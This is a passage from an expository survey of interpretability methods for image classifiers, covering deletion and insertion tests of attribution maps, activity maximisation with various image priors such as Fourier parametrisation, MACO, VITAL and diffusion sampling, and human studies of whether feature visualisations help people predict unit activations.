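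Møller and colleagues also argue mathematically that if the best set of n pixels is always contained in the best set of n + 1, a ranking with the largest possible area gives the best set at every size. The condition can fail when evidence is redundant. In the earlier example, f = 4 max(a, b) + c, the most damaging single removal is c, but the most damaging pair is a and b, so even the ranking with the best area can't give the best set at every size. Møller and colleagues concede that the condition is unrealistic for many models, but point out that any method that returns a single ranking has the same problem.

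If the score is instead a proxy for what the classifier relies on in ordinary pictures, an optimiser may find holes that confuse the classifier rather than pixels it normally uses. Schinagl and colleagues call deletion and insertion "proxy measures" and warn that a network trained on single pixels could exploit fine-grained artefacts and weaknesses of the classifier's architecture. They therefore remove whole regions during training, vary the size and position of the grid, and penalise isolated peaks in the map. Someone who took the score as the definition would have no reason to take these precautions.

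The definition seems to me too narrow for the uses people have in mind. A developer looking for a spurious feature wants to know what the classifier does with intact photographs rather than ones with parts removed. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether optimised maps fail to show this.

If a map scores well by exploiting one way of replacing pixels, it should lose its lead when the test replaces them differently. Møller and colleagues trained a version of Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt with noise as the only replacement, then tested it with black for deletion and blur for insertion. It scored 0.465, compared with 0.468 for the version trained on all three. This is good evidence that the score doesn't depend on exploiting one replacement, but the maps could still exploit a weakness of the model to replaced pixels in general.

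The results for AHA are more mixed. On 5,000 pictures that the classifier recognised with high confidence, AHA without extra steps scored 0.716 for insertion minus deletion, and TIS scored 0.565. Under ROAD, they scored 0.555 and 0.543. AHA still came first, but its lead shrank from 0.151 to 0.012. Although the two scales aren't quite comparable, a drop this large suggests that much of the lead was specific to the kind of test AHA was trained for.

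If a map exploits a quirk of one classifier, it should do worse on another. Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA on one vision transformer and tested it on a similar one, then swapped the two. It scored 9% lower in one direction and 5.5% lower in the other than a version trained for the classifier being tested. For MDA, which optimises the score separately for each picture, the losses were 24% and 14%, so AHA seems to depend less on such quirks than MDA does. However, a small loss is hard to interpret, because a faithful map should change if the classifiers rely on different features, and similar classifiers may share the same weaknesses.

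Schinagl and colleagues trained a classifier further on pictures in which every pair of sunglasses came with a white circle. This classifier was new to AHA, whose maps at first marked the usual features but shifted to the circle during the extra steps. This is stronger evidence than another high score because the circle was deliberately added to the training pictures, although the evidence consists of example pictures.

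Some of the other checks don't distinguish between the two readings. With Ra-NEM's maps, blacking out only 16.8% of a picture was enough to change ResNet50's answer, compared with 24.2% for RISE, but a ranking that exploits holes would do well at this too. Ra-NEM's maps also changed almost completely when Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights. This shows that the maps depend on the classifier, but maps that exploit holes would depend on it too. AHA's maps follow the outlines of objects closely, which makes them plausible but not necessarily faithful.

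A more direct check would be to train optimised maps for two versions of a classifier, one of which has been trained on images with missing pixels. If the optimised maps' advantage over ordinary methods comes from exploiting the classifier's response to missing pixels, it should be smaller for that version.

### Very large pictures and text

The logarithmic steps that Danese and colleagues use for very large pictures can distinguish maps that steps of 1% can't. In a picture of a billion pixels, all the evidence might lie in 100,000 of them, or 0.01%. One map might rank these pixels first, while another ranks nine million irrelevant pixels ahead of them. With steps of 1%, the tester removes ten million pixels at a time, so the first step removes all the evidence whichever map is used, and both maps get the same score.

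Suppose instead that the tester measures the output after removing 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, and that the output falls from 1 to 0 once all the evidence is gone. The output is still 1 at two of these seven points with the good map and at four with the bad map, so the average outputs are 0.29 and 0.57. But the averages now depend on the starting point. If the tester starts at 0.01%, they become 0 and 0.4. Scores on a logarithmic scale are therefore comparable only if the steps are the same.

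The test also works for language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A tester can remove the tokens that an explanation ranks highest, or keep only those, and record how the probability of the model's answer changes. But two explanations can keep the same number of tokens and different amounts of information. For example, when a model classifies the review "Casablanca was not good" as positive or negative, one explanation might keep "not" and "good", while another might keep "Casa" and "blanca", two pieces of a single name. The explanation that keeps more information may preserve the answer better for that reason alone, even if it ranks the tokens no better. A fairer comparison would let both keep the same amount of information, measured for instance by how hard the kept tokens are to predict.

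## How activity maximisation produces an image

Activity maximisation needs neither a photograph nor an attribution map. It keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image, step by step, until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. Erhan and colleagues wrote the problem as

x* = argmax a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, and argmax stands for the image that makes a(x) largest. The length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without a limit on the length, one could often raise the activation just by scaling up all the pixel values. For a(x) they used the neuron's weighted sum plus its constant, before applying the function σ.

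For a deep network no formula gives the answer, so they climbed towards it:

1. Give every pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to every pixel.
3. Move the image a small step in the direction of the gradient.
4. Rescale the image to the average length of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more, or until a maximum number of updates.

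They did this from nine random starting images per unit and kept the result with the highest activation.

Much of the later work replaces the fixed length with a penalty R(x), which is large for images that the researcher wants to avoid, and maximises a(x) − R(x). Nguyen and colleagues write the update as

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x_t − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x_t

where ε₁ and ε₂ set the step sizes. Training a network uses the same kind of gradient but adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone.

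### An example with two pixels

A unit that reads two pixels, p and q, might compute a(x) = 3p + 4q. Among images with a length of at most 1, (0.6, 0.8) gives the highest activation, 5, and it points in the same direction as the weights (3, 4). Erhan and colleagues note that the best image points in the direction of the weights for any neuron in a network's first layer, because the neuron's sum is a linear function of the pixels.

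Now drop the limit and subtract half the squared length instead:

3p + 4q − ½(p² + q²)

The gradient is (3 − p, 4 − q), which is zero at (3, 4), where the activation is 25. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.5, the search gives (1.5, 2), (2.25, 3) and (2.625, 3.5), halving the remaining distance each time. Stopping after two steps would give an activation of 18.75.

The unit determines the direction of both solutions, and the constraint determines their magnitude. An activation of 25 is therefore not in itself better than one of 5, and the two can be compared only if both searches used the same constraint and converged.

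Some constraints change the direction of the best image. If each pixel has to lie between −1 and 1, the best image is (1, 1), as it would be for any other unit with two positive weights. Erhan and colleagues tried to keep the pixels of their digit images between 0 and 1, the range of the training data, and got worse results. They decided that a picture of what a unit detects need not be a valid image.

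They worked with small networks and small images, 28 by 28 pixels for handwritten digits and 12 by 12 for patches of photographs. Most of the nine starts led to roughly the same pattern, even for units in the third layer, where one would expect many separate peaks. When they showed each pattern to the other units, it mostly activated the unit they had made it for. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the search no longer converged on a single pattern. They suspected that larger images are too varied for one pattern to represent what a unit responds to.

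### Choosing the target

The researcher also has to choose a(x), and *Feature Visualization* lists the common options. One is the activation of a single neuron at one position. Another is the sum of a channel's activations over all positions, which Olah and colleagues used for most of their images. A neuron's activation depends on only part of the image, so maximising it tends to produce one pattern in one place, while maximising a channel can repeat the pattern everywhere because every copy adds to the sum. Maximising the sum of squared activations over an entire layer gives DeepDream images, which exaggerate whatever the layer already responds to.

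Activity maximisation for a class can target either the score before the softmax or the probability after it, and the two can give quite different images. Suppose a classifier computes a score of 3p + 4q for "hartebeest" and 3p for "impala", where p stands for antelope horns and q for the hartebeest's coat. If the vector (p, q) can have a length of at most 1, maximising the hartebeest score gives (0.6, 0.8), which shows both features. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, 4q, so maximising it gives (0, 1), which shows no horns even though the hartebeest score depends on them.

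Nguyen and colleagues prefer the probability because the image then shows what is specific to the unit. In practice, they say, an image made for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from the scores. The usual explanation is that a search can raise a probability by lowering the other classes' scores. If a third pixel lowered the impala score and did nothing else, the search would brighten it in the hartebeest image, even though it has no effect on the hartebeest score. Olah and colleagues also suggest that the softmax may make the search harder.

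Single neurons may also be the wrong thing to visualise. Olah and colleagues found a neuron whose images showed cats, foxes and cars. Researchers can instead maximise a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Adding a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often looked interpretable too, but less often than single neurons. Olah and colleagues said they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions.

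Sparse autoencoders are a more recent way to find directions. Each is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) visualises such features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. The image describes a feature of the autoencoder, so we can learn about DINOv3 from it only as far as the autoencoder has captured the layer correctly.

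### Why a free search produces noise

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A linear unit might give each of them a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, in no visible pattern. Changing every number by 0.1, with the same sign as its weight, raises the activation by about 15. Changes of the same size with random signs typically move the activation by only about 0.04, because they mostly cancel out. The gradient contains the sign of every weight, so the search finds the first kind of change immediately, and the result looks like noise. Photographs rarely match so many tiny weights at once, so training does little to remove them.

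Deep networks aren't linear, but the search still follows the gradient and can change every pixel separately. Many networks also shrink their activation grids in later layers by skipping positions or merging neighbours, and Olah and colleagues show that these operations leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They don't claim to understand the noise fully, and carefully tuning the step size didn't remove it. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects in photographs tends to appear too, but the noise dominates.

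Image priors suppress the noise, but each one brings in information that doesn't come from the unit. Something may therefore appear in the image, or be missing from it, because of the prior rather than the unit.

### Smoothness penalties

The simplest priors discourage differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty R(x) can be the sum of these differences over the whole image, known as total variation, or the researcher can blur the image slightly after every step. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new priors because earlier optimised images had been hard to recognise.

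The trouble is that edges are also differences between neighbouring pixels. Return to the two pixels, with the penalty on squared length, and add a smoothness penalty of (p − q)²:

| Unit | Best image without smoothness | Activation | Best image with smoothness | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3p + 4q | (3, 4) | 25 | (3.4, 3.6) | 24.6 |
| 3p − 4q | (3, −4) | 25 | (0.2, −1.2) | 5.4 |

The second unit detects an edge, with p bright and q dark. The penalty hardly affects the first unit but reduces the edge detector's contrast from 7 to 1.4, so its best image looks like a faint smudge. A bilateral filter reduces this problem because it smooths flat areas and spares strong edges, but the filter then determines which edges are strong enough to keep.

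### Random shifts and rotations

One can also require that the image still produces a high activation after a small change. Before each step, the search shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random, so that it maximises the average activation over many slightly different versions.

For a row of four pixels with values between −1 and 1, a unit with the weights 1, −1, 1, −1 has an activation of 4 when the image has the same values as the weights. Shifting the image by one pixel, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front, changes the activation to −4, so the average is 0. If the weights and the image are 1, 1, −1, −1 instead, the two activations are 4 and 0, and the average is 2. Random shifts therefore penalise fine patterns, such as pixel-level noise, much more than coarse ones.

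Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A unit that responds to dogs or wheels should tolerate these modest changes, but the resulting image will be misleading for a unit that responds to stripes one pixel wide or to lines at one exact angle. Random cropping probably also encourages repetition, since an image filled with copies of the same pattern still contains one wherever the crop falls.

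### The Fourier parametrisation

The Fourier transform converts an image's pixels into the strengths and positions of waves of light and dark, and it can be reversed to recover the pixels. Slow waves make up broad areas and fast waves make up fine detail. Olah and colleagues ran the search on the waves instead of the pixels, scaling them so that slow waves count for more, as they do in photographs. They also removed the correlation between the colour channels, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

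The search can build the same images from waves as from pixels, but it reaches them differently. Suppose the method stores a slow wave with a scale factor of 10 and a fast one with a factor of 1, and the activation is equally sensitive to both. One step of plain gradient ascent then changes the slow wave 100 times as much, because the factor multiplies the gradient and then multiplies the resulting change when the method rebuilds the image. Broad shapes therefore appear before noise.

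This makes the stopping rule part of the prior. Olah and colleagues stopped after 2,560 steps, but the search kept improving when they allowed exponentially more, so it had not reached a maximum. They weren't certain whether the waves only speed up the search or also change where it ends. Someone who sees broad, soft shapes in such a picture can't tell whether the unit responds most strongly to them or the search stopped before adding finer details.

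The method worked well on networks from before 2016 but not on deeper ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues used it on a vision transformer to make ten images for each of 1,000 classes. On average, the images had far more of their energy in fine detail than real photographs do. The researchers didn't see this excess in older networks such as VGG, and adding more random transformations didn't remove it.

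### Generator networks

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, let a second network draw the image. They trained this generator to rebuild photographs from 4,096 activations inside a classifier called CaffeNet, together with a loss that rewards realistic results. The search then adjusts the 4,096 numbers, known as the code h, instead of the pixels:

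h* = argmax [ a(G(h)) − R(h) ]

The generator turns the code h into an image, G(h). The gradient passes back through the classifier to the image and then through the generator to the code. A small change in the code alters many pixels together, so the search can no longer adjust each one separately. The images look almost real, and *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* reports that the generator generalises well to other datasets and "somewhat well" to other architectures.

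With weaker priors, an image made for "bell pepper" often contains scattered pieces of pepper. Nguyen and colleagues ask in their survey whether the network has learned the shape of a whole pepper or only its shiny green skin. An image from a generator can't settle this, because if the generator has learned to draw whole peppers, it will draw one even for a unit that responds only to the skin.

In the two-pixel example, a generator that can draw only uniform patches, with p = q, would do even worse. With a length of at most 1, its best image for the edge detector 3p − 4q is a dark patch with no edge, (−0.71, −0.71), which gives an activation of 0.71 instead of 5. Someone who knew how high the activation should be could take the low value as a warning.

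### Fixed magnitudes

Fel and colleagues wanted realistic images without a generator. Their method, MACO, uses the prior that Picard and colleagues later applied to their replacement image. It fixes each wave's magnitude, or strength, at the average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only its phase, or position:

φ* = argmax a(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. Fine detail can no longer dominate the image because its total strength is fixed. Experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly from the phases motivated the choice to fix the magnitudes.

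MACO still needs random noise and random crops, which cover about a quarter of the image on average. It also averages the gradients over the search to produce a transparency map, which fades out the areas that the search hardly used. SmoothGrad similarly averages gradients, but over noisy copies of an image.

Fel and colleagues switched these parts off one after another on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. They recorded the class score that the images reached and a measure of how far the images were from photographs of the class, judged by the network's own intermediate activations:

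| Method | Class score | Distance from photographs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 572 |
| without transparency map | 5.05 | 618 |
| also without crops | 8.18 | 680 |
| also without noise | 11.7 | 707 |
| Fourier method | 3.22 | 673 |
| without transformations | 12.4 | 736 |

The images with the highest scores are the least like photographs. However, MACO beats the Fourier method on both measures even though it searches a smaller set of images, probably because the two methods used different transformations and neither search found the best image available to it.

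Fel and colleagues also tested the images on six other classifiers. For images made from a ResNet, these classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of MACO's images as the intended class, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier method's. This suggests that the images contain features of the class that many networks use. But the test doesn't measure faithfulness, because other networks should fail to recognise an accurate image of a feature that only one network uses.

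The fixed magnitudes give every image the same overall amount of fine detail, and the search can only decide where to put it. Images for a unit that responds to clear sky and a unit that responds to gravel therefore both get an average amount. Fel and colleagues concede that realistic images need not be good explanations, and that showing a spurious feature may require an image whose waves differ from those of natural photographs.

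### Matching activations instead of maximising them

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a new image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of about 50 reference images, instead of maximising the unit's activation. The references are random photographs of the class being visualised or, for a neuron inside the network, the image patches that activate it most.

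The method compares the new image with the references one channel at a time, ignoring position. Suppose a channel has the values 2, 8, 7 and 1 at four positions in the new image, while its sorted values in the references are typically 0, 0, 1 and 9. The method assigns the largest reference value to the position with the largest value in the new image, the next largest to the next, and so on, so the target is 0, 9, 1, 0. The search reduces the squared differences from this target. This pushes the second strong response from 7 towards 1, which keeps a pattern that occurs once in real photographs from filling the whole picture.

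Reference images also share features unrelated to the unit. For example, photographs that activate a beak detector may all show grass. For neurons inside the network, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance to the unit, which they calculate with layer-wise relevance propagation. The quality of the visualisation is then limited by the quality of that attribution method, which remains unsettled after perturbation testing.

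They used ResNet50 to classify the images that each method had made from it. It assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, but only 29.4% of MACO's and 21.3% of the Fourier method's. The latter two results are poor for methods designed to maximise the class score, and much worse than Fel and colleagues' own tests would suggest. The two groups used different networks and image sizes, so the success of a search seems to depend a good deal on the settings.

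VITAL's basic objective for classes doesn't include the class score, so the classifier's final weights have no influence on the picture. If someone swapped the weights for "tiger" and "bell pepper", the method would still produce the same tiger, and the swap would show up only when the picture was classified.

Görgün and colleagues also added photographs from outside the class to the references. They checked the resulting images with ResNet50 and with CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text:

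| Outside photographs added | Correct according to ResNet50 (%) | Correct according to CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.90 | 66.62 |
| 5 | 99.97 | 61.03 |
| 10 | 99.83 | 56.20 |
| 20 | 99.93 | 47.30 |

The unit was the same throughout, so the references alone changed the pictures. ResNet50's verdict gave no hint of it.

### Sampling instead of searching for the best image

Zhou and colleagues object to showing a single best image, however realistic the prior makes it, because the most likely outcome can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that sequence almost never occurs. They propose describing a unit by a collection of images that activates the unit strongly on average and otherwise stays as close as possible to natural images.

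Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images, q(x) its probability in the new collection and s(x) the unit's activation. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over the new collection, which is zero if the two distributions are identical. The problem is to minimise KL(q‖p) while the average of s(x) is at least some level m. The solution is

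q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z

where β grows with m, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each natural image keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that rises with the activation.

With only three kinds of image, the effect of β = 2.3 looks like this:

| Kind of image | Activation | Share among natural images | Share in the new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 32% |
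| B | 1 | 9% | 32% |
| C | 2 | 1% | 36% |

Activity maximisation would show only C, whereas selecting all images with an activation above 0 would show B nine times out of ten. Zhou and colleagues' second objection to looking up the strongest photographs in a dataset is that most photographs above any cut-off lie just above it, so a slightly different cut-off can change many of the photographs selected.

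If s(x) is the logarithm of a class probability and β is 1, the formula gives the distribution of natural images of that class, according to the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier form of this idea, a 2016 method that adds noise at every step of the search to try to sample from this distribution instead of finding the best image.

Zhou and colleagues draw their own samples with a diffusion model, which starts with noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step they estimate the finished image and nudge it in the direction that raises s. They compared their method with MACO on 100 features of DINOv3, tuning both to reach a similar activation (about 16). Their images scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, and MACO's scored 0.42. This difference is expected, since a diffusion model has learned to produce natural-looking images. Their method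 is slower than MACO and needs more memory.

A diffusion model can add whatever usually accompanies a feature in photographs, for the same reason a generator can. If the unit responds to wings, the samples will probably show whole birds. Zhou and colleagues accept that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural evidence that the model uses. Several samples help a little, because one can check whether the bird is in all of them.

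### Several images for one unit

Even without sampling, one can search for more than one maximiser. For example, among images x = (p, q) of length 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) maximise the unit a(x) = max(p, q). A single search finds only one of them, depending on where it starts.

Earlier attempts to find more images that activate a unit started the search from the averages of different clusters of training photographs, or maximised two units together, such as "bird" and "candles", to get birds in different settings. Olah and colleagues optimise several images at once and add a diversity term that rewards differences between them. The term compares which channels are active together in each image, a measure taken from work on artistic style.

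Without the diversity term, one neuron's image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Adding the term produced some images without eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds to fur. Photographs that strongly activated the neuron mostly supported this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture much like dog fur.

The term rewards difference even when the unit has only one kind of preferred image. The unit 3p + 4q, for example, has only one best image. If we require two images of length 1 at right angles to each other, the best pair is (0.99, 0.14) and (−0.14, 0.99), each with an activation of 3.54 instead of 5. Someone looking at the pair would probably conclude that the unit responds to either pixel on its own. The lower activations are a clue that the term has pushed the images away from the maximum. Olah and colleagues saw unrelated details, such as eyes, appear in images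 from real networks for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how different the images should be, or which measure of difference to use.

### The strongest photographs in a dataset

The main alternative to activity maximisation is to look up the photographs in a dataset that activate the unit most. This involves no search that could go wrong, and every image is natural. Researchers commonly look at the top nine, but these may all show only one of several things the unit responds to. Erhan and colleagues saw no obvious way to decide how many images to keep or how to combine them. However, a dataset also contains images that activate the unit only moderately or not at all, which an ordinary search for the maximum never shows.

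Görgün and colleagues tested whether optimised images activate neurons more strongly than photographs do. For 90 neurons inside ResNet50, they compared the images from each method with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. A randomly chosen optimised image gave a higher activation than a randomly chosen photograph from this set 31% of the time for the Fourier method, 26% for MACO and 56% for VITAL. So with the priors and settings used here, the Fourier method and MACO usually produced lower activations than a search through existing photographs, although both are built to maximise activation.

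If two features always occur together, a whole dataset has the same problem as the single photograph of the bird on the branch, but optimisation can separate them. Suppose that p and q are equal in every photograph. The units 3p + 4q, 7p and 7q then give identical activations on the whole dataset, so they have the same top photographs. Activity maximisation with the length of (p, q) limited to at most 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively, which distinguishes the three units. Olah and colleagues give this ability to separate features as their first reason to optimise.

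But none of these three images could occur in the dataset, because p and q differ in each. The three units behave identically on every photograph the network will receive. A prior strict enough to allow only natural images, with p = q, would turn all three images into (0.71, 0.71) and hide the difference again. How much that matters depends on whether one wants to know what a unit computes or how it responds to ordinary photographs.

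## Whether the images help people predict what a unit responds to

A feature visualisation is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. To test this, researchers can show people the images for a unit, ask them to predict how it will respond to new pictures, and compare their predictions with the real activations, which anyone with access to the network can compute.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed a forced-choice test of this kind in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In a typical trial, the participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible. Two new photographs, the query images, appear between the two sets. One is from near the top of the unit's activation range and the other is from near the bottom. The participant picks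 the one they think activates the unit more, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the answer. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Scores on such a test are easy to overrate because random guessing alone gets about half the trials right. If someone knows the answer on a fraction k of the trials and guesses on the rest, they will be right on about k + (1 − k)/2 of all trials. On this assumption, a score of 82% means they knew the answer on about 64% of trials, and a score of 60% means they knew it on about 20%.

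### Synthetic images against photographs

Borowski and colleagues tested channels of Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet), using feature visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' method. Their baseline was the ImageNet photographs that activate each channel most. In their first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels from nine layers. They got 82% right with feature visualisations, 92% with photographs, and close to chance without any reference images.

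The synthetic images helped, but the baseline photographs helped more, both overall and in most layers. When participants answered correctly, they were also much more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. Nine of the 45 channels looked especially easy to interpret, and most of these came from a selection that Olah and colleagues had published. Participants did only slightly better on these nine, so published examples are probably not much more informative than the rest.

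The second experiment used 80 channels and 23 people, 13 of whom had no experience with such networks. They did about as well as the experts. Borowski and colleagues also varied how many reference images people saw:

| Reference images shown | Feature visualisations (% correct) | Photographs (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating | 64 | 73 |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 72 | 91 |

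The second row repeats the set-up of the first experiment with mostly different channels and people. The result for photographs hardly changed, but the result for feature visualisations was ten percentage points lower, so the original 82% for feature visualisations seems less reliable than the original figure for photographs.

One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the query images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how units behave on natural images. That is a good answer unless the goal is to learn what a unit computes in general.

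The feature visualisations also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Görgün and colleagues found that the same method usually produced weaker activation than the best photographs, but they used a different network. Stopping the search once the activation matched that of the photographs didn't produce better references. These images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

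### Predicting what happens when part of a picture is covered

Someone can do well on this task while being wrong about what the unit responds to. If birds usually sit on branches, a person who thinks that a bird detector responds to branches will still pick the right photograph. Feature visualisations should help with this problem, because they can separate features that usually occur together.

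Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore changed the query images in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit, and in each copy they covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels with the average colour of the pixels underneath. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

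This task comes closer to testing causal understanding because participants have to predict the effect of an intervention. Both copies of the image show the same scene, so recognising the general kind of picture doesn't help. If the scene is a bird on a branch, they have to decide whether covering the bird or the branch would lower the unit's activation more.

Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions. The paper's two first authors also did the task, as an estimate of how well people can do:

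| Reference images | Crowd workers (% correct) | The two experts (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67 | 69 |
| Photographs | 67 | 73 |
| Both kinds mixed | 67 | 68 |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 62 |

All four kinds of reference images helped a little, and feature visualisations had no significant advantage over the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines an explanation's utility as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By this measure, feature visualisations had a utility of about 30 percentage points in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, but only 7 or 8 in this one.

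People can score 60% without references because some parts of a photograph are generally more important than others. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. Both rules came within about four points of the participants who used the references.

Still, feature visualisations had trailed photographs by ten points or more in the original task, and among the crowd workers they now matched them. Perhaps feature visualisations separate features somewhat better, which made up for their being harder to read. But every condition was so close to the baseline that there was little room for a difference to show.

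The task uses squares of a fixed size, which can't always cover the decisive part of a picture neatly. Participants tended to be less accurate when the two squares had similar effects on the activation. The covered pictures may also be unfamiliar to the network, as in the pixel perturbation test. This matters less here because both copies have a square of the same size, although one square may create sharper edges than the other.

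### Larger networks are no easier to interpret

All these results come from a single network, introduced in 2014. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since each unit might have to represent fewer features. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this by using Borowski and colleagues' original task to compare nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had trained on about 1 million pictures and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

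With photographs as references, people answered roughly 80% of the questions correctly for every network. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were harder to interpret than GoogLeNet, and none of the newer networks was easier. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs for every network Zimmermann and colleagues tested them on. The team didn't make any for vision transformers because one step in the available method seemed hard to justify.

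The comparison between networks is more reliable for photographs than for feature visualisations. Researchers had developed most of the visualisation settings on GoogLeNet, which may have given that network an advantage. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of search steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but left the other settings unchanged. They also tested only single units. If the newer networks represent features as directions across many units, those features might be easy to interpret even though the units aren't.

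### A program in place of the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a network trained to judge how similar two pictures look to people. For each query image q, the program computes

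Δ(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋)

where E₊ is the set of strongly activating reference images, E₋ is the set of weakly activating ones, and s is the average similarity between q and the images in a set. The probability of a correct answer is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋))))

where q₊ is the query image that activates the unit more, q₋ is the other one, and c is a constant fitted to human answers for 5% of the units. For example, q₊ might have an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q₋ has 0.35 and 0.45. The two differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so with c = 5 the probability is 0.88. The machine interpretability score of a unit is the average of p over 20 pairs of query images.

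With photographs as references, the score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units. Only about 30 people had judged each unit, so we would expect even a perfect measure to correlate at only 0.82. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98.

Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to predict how accurately people would do the task. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, leaving out units that people had already judged. Scores averaged 0.99 in the high group and about 0.6 in the low group. The accuracy of 236 new participants came close to these values.

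They used the program to compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet had the highest interpretability score, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5). In a ResNet-50, the score peaked after the first of 100 passes through the training data and then declined. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that networks first learn simple features such as colours and later replace them with more complex ones.

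The program's success also raises doubts about what the forced-choice task measures. The program only compares how alike the pictures look, without identifying what the unit responds to. Since this predicts human accuracy so well, participants may also be mostly judging how alike the pictures look. Photographs would then make better references partly because they look more like the query images. The correlation doesn't prove this, because a unit that responds to one clear feature will usually also have reference images that look alike.

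Other measures of this kind often did better than the participants in user studies for *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). These were computed scores of how clear, similar or mixed a unit's example images are.

### Whether better image priors would help

The three studies with human participants all used feature visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method. Newer priors produce more natural-looking images, and people might learn more from those.

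The 2023 study provides some evidence that clearer images help people more. One of its nine networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. Following the gradients of such a network produces noise less often, so the images look clearer with the same prior. People did significantly better with its feature visualisations than with those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped far more. Since the two networks also differ in what they have learned, the improvement may not come from clearer images alone.

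Zhou and colleagues asked four people and two AI models to rate sets of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly each set showed a shared concept. The raters didn't know which method had produced each set. Images from Zhou and colleagues' diffusion method got higher ratings than those from MACO and DiffExplainer. But the raters didn't have to predict activations, so a set of sharp, consistent pictures of birds would get a high rating even if the feature responded only to wings.

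If participants mainly match pictures by their appearance, a more natural prior should raise their scores in the forced-choice task whether or not it shows the unit's feature more accurately. The occlusion task would be a better test of new priors, because a prior that adds the rest of the bird to an image of a wing doesn't help participants decide which part of the bird the unit responds to.

### Raising and lowering a feature in a photograph

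Instead of building an image from scratch, one can start with a real photograph, change a single feature inside the network and look at the result. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, do this for features that sparse autoencoders find in two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. To change a feature in one square patch of a picture, Gu and colleagues take the patch's list of activations h and compute

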